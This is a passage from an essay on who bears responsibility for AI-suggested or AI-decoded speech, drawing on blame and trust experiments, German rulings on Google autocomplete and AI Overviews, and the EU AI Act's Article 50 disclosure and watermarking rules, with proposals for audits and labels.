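People do not always divide responsibility as these arguments recommend. In *AI as a moral crumple zone*, Hohenstein and Jung (2020) had 113 students exchange messages with a partner who was secretly working for the researchers. Each pair had ten minutes to agree on a ranking of nine people for five places in a lifeboat. The partner followed either an agreeable or an uncooperative script. Some pairs used WhatsApp, and others used Google Allo, which offered ready-made "smart replies".

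After a failed conversation, students who had used WhatsApp assigned their partner 83.5% of the responsibility on average, compared with 64.0% with Allo. Students assigned themselves about the same share with both apps, and assigned the remaining 16% or so to Allo's AI. They also trusted the uncooperative partner more when they had used Allo. After a successful conversation, students did not reliably assign the AI any responsibility.

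Students blamed the AI for the failure even though the partner never used one of its smart replies. A "moral crumple zone" originally meant a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure, but here the AI took blame for a person's failure. The comparison is limited because each of the four groups had only about 24 students after exclusions, and the two apps differed in other ways. Only the Allo users could assign blame to an AI, and offering that third option may itself have drawn some blame away from the partner.

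People seem much less lenient about publishing false information. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI–generated content*, surveyed 1,802 people in the United States, the United Kingdom, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who wrote a blog post either by hand, with a standard language model, or with a model trained on Robin's earlier writing, then skimmed the post and published it. The post contained either helpful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

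Participants gave Robin less credit for writing the post with the standard model than for writing it by hand, by 12 points in China, 19 in the United Kingdom and 25 in the United States. Using the model did not reliably reduce blame in any of these countries. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI, by 11 points with the standard model and 13 with the personalised one. One American participant wrote, "If you publish it under your name, it's your responsibility." A programming error left Singapore without usable results for the handwritten post.

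The personalised model restored most of Robin's credit. In the three countries where the comparison was possible, that credit was not reliably lower than for a handwritten post. This fits Maslen and Rainey's suggestion that having written and endorsed similar things before can help make a predicted sentence one's own. That history does not make the sentence true, however, and training the model did not reduce Robin's blame.

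The two experiments differ in what participants had to explain. In the lifeboat task, students wondered why a partner was being difficult, and the AI in the app gave them another possible explanation. Robin's fault was publishing a post after barely reading it, and an AI's involvement doesn't excuse that. Nora's accusation against Hale resembles Robin's post. If readers judge her as these participants judged Robin, the grey text will somewhat reduce the credit she gets for a good comment but only slightly reduce the blame she gets for a false one.

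A third paper, *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) by Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues, reports two studies in which a total of 399 people judged imagined senders. Participants treated a message as weaker evidence of the sender's moral character when a label mentioned AI assistance. The researchers describe the label as a "dampener" that makes a thank-you note seem hollow and a criticism less damaging. None of these experiments tested whether listeners react to neuroprostheses in the same way. If they do, the manager may take a heartfelt complaint from Martin less seriously than it deserves.

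Users may also feel less answerable than they are. *Owning what one did not make*, a 2026 paper on creative work with AI, hypothesizes that people who had little influence over creative decisions will feel less need to answer for the result, especially if they see the system as having intentions. The paper stresses that this would not excuse a publisher from checking the work. If the hypothesis is right, designs that reduce the writer's part in a text could also make her less careful with it.

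### When a company answers for a prediction

Hale may want more than a correction from Nora, because the assistant could suggest the same accusation to other people. German courts have dealt with a similar problem in search autocomplete. In 2010 the founder of a company that sold food supplements and cosmetics found that when he typed his name into Google, it suggested adding "Scientology" and "Betrug" (fraud). He said he had no connection with either, and that no search result supported one.

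Two lower courts rejected his claim. The appeal court in Cologne reasoned that the suggestions meant only that other users had searched for these words together, or that the words appeared in linked pages, which was true. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH, overturned that decision in *Google "Autocomplete"* (2013). It held that users expect a suggestion to have some real connection with the name they typed, so the pairing implied that the man was linked to fraud. Because Google's program had created the pairing, it was Google's own content, and the company could not rely on the legal protection for hosting other people's material.

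Even so, the BGH did not make Google liable for every harmful suggestion. It considered the software a legitimate business activity and thought checking all suggestions in advance would be an unreasonable burden. Google generally had to check suggestions only after it learned of a violation, and then had to prevent such violations in future. The court sent the case back to Cologne to decide whether Google had breached that duty. The man mainly sought an order to stop the suggestions. Such an order does not require proof of fault, and compensation is available only within narrow limits.

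On 28 May 2026, Munich's Regional Court I took a stricter view of AI Overviews, the summaries Google shows with its search results. Connor (2026) reports in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that overviews had falsely linked publishers to subscription traps and fraud by mixing them up with other companies and inventing connections. Google argued that users could check the linked sources and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this because each overview was a complete statement in Google's own words and gave readers no sign that it was unreliable.

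The court also declined to apply the autocomplete rule. The law firm DAC Beachcroft explains that the publishers could not sue the websites the overview drew on, since those sites had never made the false statements. Without direct liability, there might have been no one to hold responsible for them. According to the law firm SKW Schwarz, Google's autocomplete had suggested "Betrugsmasche" (scam) after a publisher's name, and selecting it brought up the overview. Google said it would appeal, and the ruling was not yet final in June.

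Neither court ruled on writing assistants. A suggestion that Hale owns shares in car parks is newly composed, like an overview, and may have no earlier source for him to sue. But Nora did more than read the sentence, which the assistant showed her as a draft. She published it. A court could hold her liable for the post and still require the company to stop suggesting the accusation.

A duty that begins with a complaint also works less well for language models. A search engine can block the pairing of a name with "fraud", but a model may word the same accusation differently each time. By the time Hale learns of it, several people may have posted different versions. This is a good reason to test before release how assistants complete sentences about real people, even if nobody can check every suggestion.

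### Dividing the duties

Each party's duties should depend on what they can know and do. Before she posts, Nora can check whether Hale owns shares, and afterwards she can correct or withdraw the claim. She cannot inspect the assistant's hidden instructions, so she can't reasonably be expected to find every slant in them. Martin has no duty to polish small talk, but he should use a draft for serious accusations if his device and health allow it, and he should say when a sentence is only roughly right.

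Developers can measure things that users cannot, such as how often a decoder turns a refusal into consent, or whether an assistant favours one side. They should test for these failures, tell users about them, and give users ways to stop, correct and disown a sentence. Drafted replies should not add facts the user has not supplied. When someone reports a false claim, the developer should look for reworded versions as well as the exact sentence.

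The deployer is the organisation that puts the system into use, such as a website, an employer or a hospital. If it chooses the hidden instructions, it is responsible for the slant even if another company trained the model. A hospital should tell Martin which filters are on and give him enough time to confirm what he means. Freudenburg and colleagues suggest that accuracy may matter more when a device is used for simple messages, such as care needs, and fluency may matter more when it is used to express opinions and emotions. Martin's complaint is about his care, so the hospital should help him get the words right even if that takes longer.

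Listeners have duties too, whether or not the claim is labeled as involving AI. The shopkeeper can ask Nora for her evidence before repeating her claim. The manager should ask Martin whether he meant "missed" or "mixed" before speaking to the nurse, and should check the medicine chart before deciding what happened. If Martin confirms the complaint, the manager should investigate it as seriously as any other patient's.

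## When AI assistance should be disclosed

Knowing that a language model helps choose Martin's words would make the manager more likely to ask him about "missed". Nora could benefit from a different disclosure, a notice that her assistant's suggestions favour one side. Researchers and regulators need figures, such as how often the assistant takes each side across thousands of requests, or how often a decoder drops the word "not".

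An AI disclosure rule can inform one of these groups and not the others, though people often argue about disclosure as if it were one thing. The shopkeeper would learn from a label on Nora's comment that software had helped to write it, but not that the software had a slant. A published audit of the assistant would reveal the slant, but not whether Nora had used the assistant.

### What EU law requires

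Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act places disclosure duties on providers, who develop an AI system or put it on the market under their own name, and on deployers, who use one under their own authority. People who use AI for purely personal purposes are not deployers.

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed some of the Act's other deadlines, but the law firm Cobalt notes that it left this one unchanged. Providers of systems already on the market had until 2 December to start marking AI output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. All the duties are now in force, and fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

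Most of the detail is in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). The European Commission (2026) approved the draft in July and said the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all translations were ready. Their web page, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), now describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

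Under Article 50(2), providers must mark AI-generated text, audio, images and video in a form that software can detect, though readers need not be able to see the mark. Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems* includes an exception for systems to the extent that they assist with "standard editing" or do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission treats spelling correction, minor polishing and translation as exempt, but not summaries or paraphrasing that changes style, structure and meaning. This distinction may be hard to apply in practice, since Röttger and colleagues cite evidence that language models alter meaning even when told to correct only the grammar.

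*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) sets out a voluntary way for providers to comply. Plain text cannot carry metadata as an image file can, so the code relies on an imperceptible watermark. One common technique makes the model slightly more likely to use words from a secretly chosen half of its vocabulary, and a detector counts how many words in a text come from that half.

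The technique needs enough text to work. Suppose 75% of the words in marked text come from the preferred half, compared with 50% in ordinary text. A marked suggestion of 11 words, like Nora's, would contain about eight preferred words, but an unmarked one would contain eight or more by chance about 11% of the time. A marked text of 200 words would contain about 150, and unmarked text of the same length would contain that many less than once in a billion times. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt "very short text" from watermarking but require it for plain text of more than 200 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Because these watermarks are still less reliable than those in very long texts, providers may restrict the detector to verified experts such as journalists, researchers and regulators.

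By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed the code, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the part for providers. The list does not include xAI, whose chatbot Brad Smith used to draft replies. Companies that do not sign have the same legal duties but must show in another way that they comply.

Article 50(4) requires a label that readers can see when a deployer publishes AI-generated or AI-altered text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The deployer can omit the label if someone has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission interprets this exception strictly. The reviewer must have relevant knowledge and examine the substance, which includes checking the facts. A spelling check or cursory approval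 does not count, and the exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review.

The editorial exception gives readers someone to hold accountable instead of information about where the words came from. This is reasonable for factual errors but works less well for opinions, because a columnist can check every fact in a paragraph and still approve wording that sounds more certain than she is.

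### Applying the law to Nora and Martin

Article 50(1) requires providers to ensure that people know when they are interacting directly with an AI system, unless it is obvious. The European Commission lists text auto-completion among the systems outside this rule, so Nora's provider does not have to notify her. A notice would not have helped her much, because the provider would only have had to tell her that she was interacting with AI, not that the AI favoured the closure.

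Her suggestion is not standard editing, because it added two reasons she had not written. But it is short enough not to need the watermark. The Commission also exempts very short outputs, such as single words and image captions, from the whole marking rule, and it is unclear whether this exemption covers an 11-word clause.

The city's traffic plan is a matter of public interest; one of the Commission's examples is an AI summary of an article about a town council's decision. Nora does not have to label her comment because she is posting as a private person. If she posted the same words for a shopkeepers' association as part of her job, the association would be the deployer and would have to either label the comment or have somebody check the claim about shoppers and take editorial responsibility for it. Pressing Tab to accept the suggested text would not meet that second condition. The shopkeeper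 reading the comment has the same interest in knowing where it came from in both cases.

The passage most relevant to Martin's decoded speech exempts AI output from marking when it "only transforms authentic human input" through assistive technology for people with disabilities. The Commission gives communication aids and customised synthetic voices as examples. It does not name neuroprostheses, but a device that decodes attempted speech fits the description. Without the exemption, Martin's provider would probably have to mark his synthetic voice, because the Commission normally requires a mark on realistic speech in a specific person's voice.

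The Commission exempts these technologies because, it says, they do not alter meaning. Martin's decoder does alter meaning when it turns "mixed" into "missed". But the provider cannot know which sentences are wrong, so the exemption makes sense only if it depends on what the device is designed to do. The exemption is less suited to a system that expands two or three decoded words into a paragraph.

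The exemption also covers only marking. The rule on published text has no matching clause for assistive technology, so it could apply if Harrell published decoded text about a public issue as part of his job. His employer could argue that faithful decoding does not count as generating or altering text. It could also treat his own careful reading as the human review and take editorial responsibility.

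A drafted reply does not transform anything Martin has tried to say, so the assistive exemption probably does not cover it, even if he plays it in the same voice as his decoded sentences. The provider might then have to mark the audio. Another exemption, for real-time content that nobody records, applies only if marking is not technically feasible and listeners know they are hearing AI output.

If Martin properly reviews the draft before he sends it, the manager is dealing with Martin and so has no right to a notice under Article 50(1). If an AI agent answered the manager's questions by itself, its provider would have to design it to disclose that it was an AI and was acting for Martin. Article 50(1) does not settle whether quickly choosing one of four drafts is a proper review.

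None of these duties would give researchers the figures they need, because a provider can comply with Article 50 without measuring how often its suggestions favour one side or its drafts add facts. The nearest requirement is in another EU law, the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest online platforms and search engines to assess risks to elections and public debate. This requirement covers a writing assistant only if it is part of such a service.

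### Journals, copyright and neurotechnology

Scientific journals ask for disclosure mainly so that a human remains responsible for the work. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors recommends that authors tell the journal whether and how they used AI to produce a submission. It also says they should not list a chatbot as an author, because it cannot take responsibility for accuracy and integrity. These recommendations bind only people who submit to journals that adopt them. The publisher Springer Nature does not require disclosure of AI copy editing, meaning improvements to the readability, grammar and style of text that people wrote. Under that policy, a researcher would not have to declare that she used AI to fix her spelling, but she would have to declare a new argument she accepted from it.

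Copyright protection depends on whether a person contributed enough expression. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2: Copyrightability* (January 2025), the US Copyright Office concluded that people keep protection for their own expression when they use AI as a tool, but that with current technology, prompts alone do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. Applicants for copyright registration must disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial. This duty does not apply to people who only post text online, and courts can disagree with the Office's analysis.

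By the same reasoning, Martin would probably not be the author of a drafted reply he had only selected, although he would still be responsible for choosing it. The Office treats tools that adapt a disabled creator's own expression more favourably. It discusses the country singer Randy Travis, who has limited speech after a stroke and released a song with a vocal made with AI. This distinction resembles the Commission's exemption for assistive technology, although that exemption concerns marking rather than legal protection.

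In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a *Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology*, which calls for explicit consent, transparency, and the protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought. It is addressed to governments and is not a treaty, so it creates no direct duty for Martin's hospital or the maker of his implant. Its principles give Martin a strong claim to know what his device records and how its software influences his words. The manager has a much weaker claim to the same information, because a full explanation of how a sentence was produced could reveal brain data or words that Martin decided not to say.

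### What disclosure does to trust

Writers have an obvious reason not to disclose that they used AI. In *The transparency dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report thirteen experiments in which people consistently trusted those who disclosed using AI less than those who did not. The people and organisations being judged included professors, supervisors, analysts and investment funds. The effect persisted however the disclosure was worded, and whether it was voluntary or compulsory. It was weaker among people who liked technology and thought AI accurate, but it did not disappear. Schilke and Reimann attribute it to a sense that using AI for such work is not quite legitimate.

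Concealing AI use is risky, however, because trust fell further when a third party exposed it. In *Artificial intelligence in communication impacts language and social relationships* (2023), Hohenstein, Kizilcec and colleagues found that people also judged a conversation partner more negatively if they suspected the partner of using suggested replies, although actual use of the replies improved how partners saw each other.

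Labeling a message as AI-written does not necessarily make it less convincing. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans AI-written arguments about public policies, labeled as the work of an AI, labeled as the work of a human expert, or unlabeled. The messages moved opinions by nearly 10 percentage points on average, and the labels made no reliable difference, even though most participants believed them.

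In two experiments with a total of 4,976 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, Altay and Gilardi (2024) found that readers considered headlines labelled as AI-generated less accurate, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. Labelling a headline false reduced its perceived accuracy about three times as much. *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated* attributes the effect of the AI label to readers assuming that AI had written the whole article without supervision.

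These experiments measured different things, so they do not contradict each other. A person can think less of a colleague for using AI and still find an argument convincing. This would be close to the worst combination for Nora's comment, because the shopkeeper might trust her less but be just as persuaded by the claim about shoppers, which is the part that needs checking. A loss of trust can also be justified. In the trust game that Röttger and colleagues ran, readers who knew nothing about the AI trusted assisted writers slightly more, and some of that trust may have rested on confidence the writers did not have. A general label cannot correct this accurately, because it lowers trust in a writer whose view the AI preserved as much as in one whose view it exaggerated.

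### The cost of a label and the risk of being misled

None of these experiments involved neuroprostheses, but they suggest how a label could harm Martin. If the manager reads "AI-generated" beside his complaint and assumes, like the newspaper readers, that a machine wrote all of it, the label will be misleading as well as harmful. "Decoded from attempted speech" would be more accurate, but if that label were compulsory outside the hospital, every email Martin sent to a stranger would reveal that he is paralysed, which the stranger has no reason to know.

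Nora can avoid a label by typing her own comment, which takes a few seconds longer, but Martin would have to give up most of what he says. A seemingly equal rule would therefore always label his speech and only occasionally label hers. People who write in a second language face similar problems. In the main study by Röttger and colleagues, AI assistance roughly quadrupled the odds that readers took a writer for a native English speaker. Someone who relies on that help to get a fair hearing would lose some of the benefit by disclosing it.

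But listeners also have interests. When Smith's friend asked for a gift idea, it mattered little whether Smith or Grok thought of the carrots. If the friend had asked whether Smith was frightened of dying, he would have wanted to know if a model had composed the answer. Otherwise he might comfort Smith about a fear Smith did not have, or miss one that none of the drafts mentioned. A doctor who asks Martin to explain the risks of surgery in his own words also needs to know, because a fluent draft could hide that Martin has not understood them.

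Martin's cloned voice makes it harder for listeners to tell a decoded sentence from a drafted one, because both sound the same, with no difference in tone or hesitation. The device can detect which function he used, so it could show a small sign on the screen whenever he plays a draft, without requiring extra time or effort from him.

### Four possible rules

The table applies four disclosure rules to the running cases.

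| Rule | Nora's accepted suggestion | Martin's decoded sentence | Martin's drafted reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label all AI use | Label | Label | Label |
| Label only changes of meaning | Label, if she notices that it added a reason | No label if correct, and probably none if wrong | Unclear, as there may be no earlier meaning to change |
| Label drafted replies but not decoding | No label | No label | Label |
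| No audience label, but audits and stance controls | Provider tests for slant | Provider tests for serious errors | Provider tests for added facts |

The best argument for labelling all AI use is that nobody has to judge whether their own use needs a label. Nora does not have to decide whether the suggestion changed her mind, and a dishonest writer cannot avoid the label by calling a ghostwritten post "light editing". A universal rule might also reduce the stigma, since the label would no longer single anyone out. But a label that common would be nearly useless. If nine comments in ten had it, the shopkeeper would learn almost nothing from it about any one of them, and readers would soon stop noticing it. Until labels became that common, people who followed the rule would be trusted less, most of all people like Martin who cannot speak without AI.

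Labelling only changes of meaning comes closer to what readers care about. A new reason or a stronger "will" might affect whether they should believe Nora, but corrected spelling does not. The rule also matches the exception for editing in Article 50(2). It fails because the person applying it often cannot see the change. Most writers in the main study by Röttger and colleagues approved the AI's version without editing it, although readers found it more extreme. Changes from inline suggestions are even harder to see, because the suggestions often arrive before the writer has settled on a meaning. The rule is almost pointless with a decoder, because Martin should correct "missed" if he notices that it is wrong, and he cannot label the error if he doesn't notice it.

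Requiring disclosure only for drafted replies avoids most of these difficulties, because the device can record whether Martin tried to say a sentence or selected it from a list. The rule protects the friend and the doctor from mistaking a machine's answer for his, and it leaves his ordinary speech alone. Its main weakness is that how a sentence was produced is only a rough guide to whose answer it is. Martin may pick a draft that says exactly what he was about to say, and the label will give the manager a reason to discount it. A decoder with a strong language model may also change his meaning without triggering any label. Drafted replies will become harder to distinguish from decoded speech as decoders use the conversation to predict what he will say. If the rule covered only neuroprostheses, it would also hold disabled people to a standard that office workers who click on suggested email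 replies do not have to meet.

The remaining option puts the duties on providers and requires no label for the audience. Providers would have to test their products for slant, reversed refusals and invented facts, give the results to regulators and independent researchers, and let users adjust how strongly suggestions state a view. This is the only one of the four rules that addresses the cause of the distortion. Warning writers about bias did not protect them, but changing the model reduced the distortion. Without a label, Martin also avoids any stigma. Providers are unlikely to do enough of this voluntarily, because users preferred the more distorted text.

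Audits have limits. Testers have to decide what counts as neutral, and the tests before the Swedish election showed how much the result depends on the wording of the request. Users can also make text more one-sided by setting a stance control to favour their own side. Above all, an audit describes averages. A regulator might learn that 2% of drafted replies add a fact, but the manager would still not know whether Martin's remark about understaffing was one of those additions.

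Audits and a narrow disclosure rule for drafted replies would therefore work better together than either would alone. The audits should cover both writing assistants and decoders. Anyone, disabled or not, should have to tell the audience when they use a drafted reply that others will rely on as the person's own account, as with consent, testimony or a formal complaint. In small talk, Martin could omit the mark showing that software drafted his reply. When the manager asks about the nights, the mark would appear beside "The ward is understaffed, and I often wait an hour for help." The manager could then ask Martin how long he waited last night, and check the rota to see whether the ward is understaffed.
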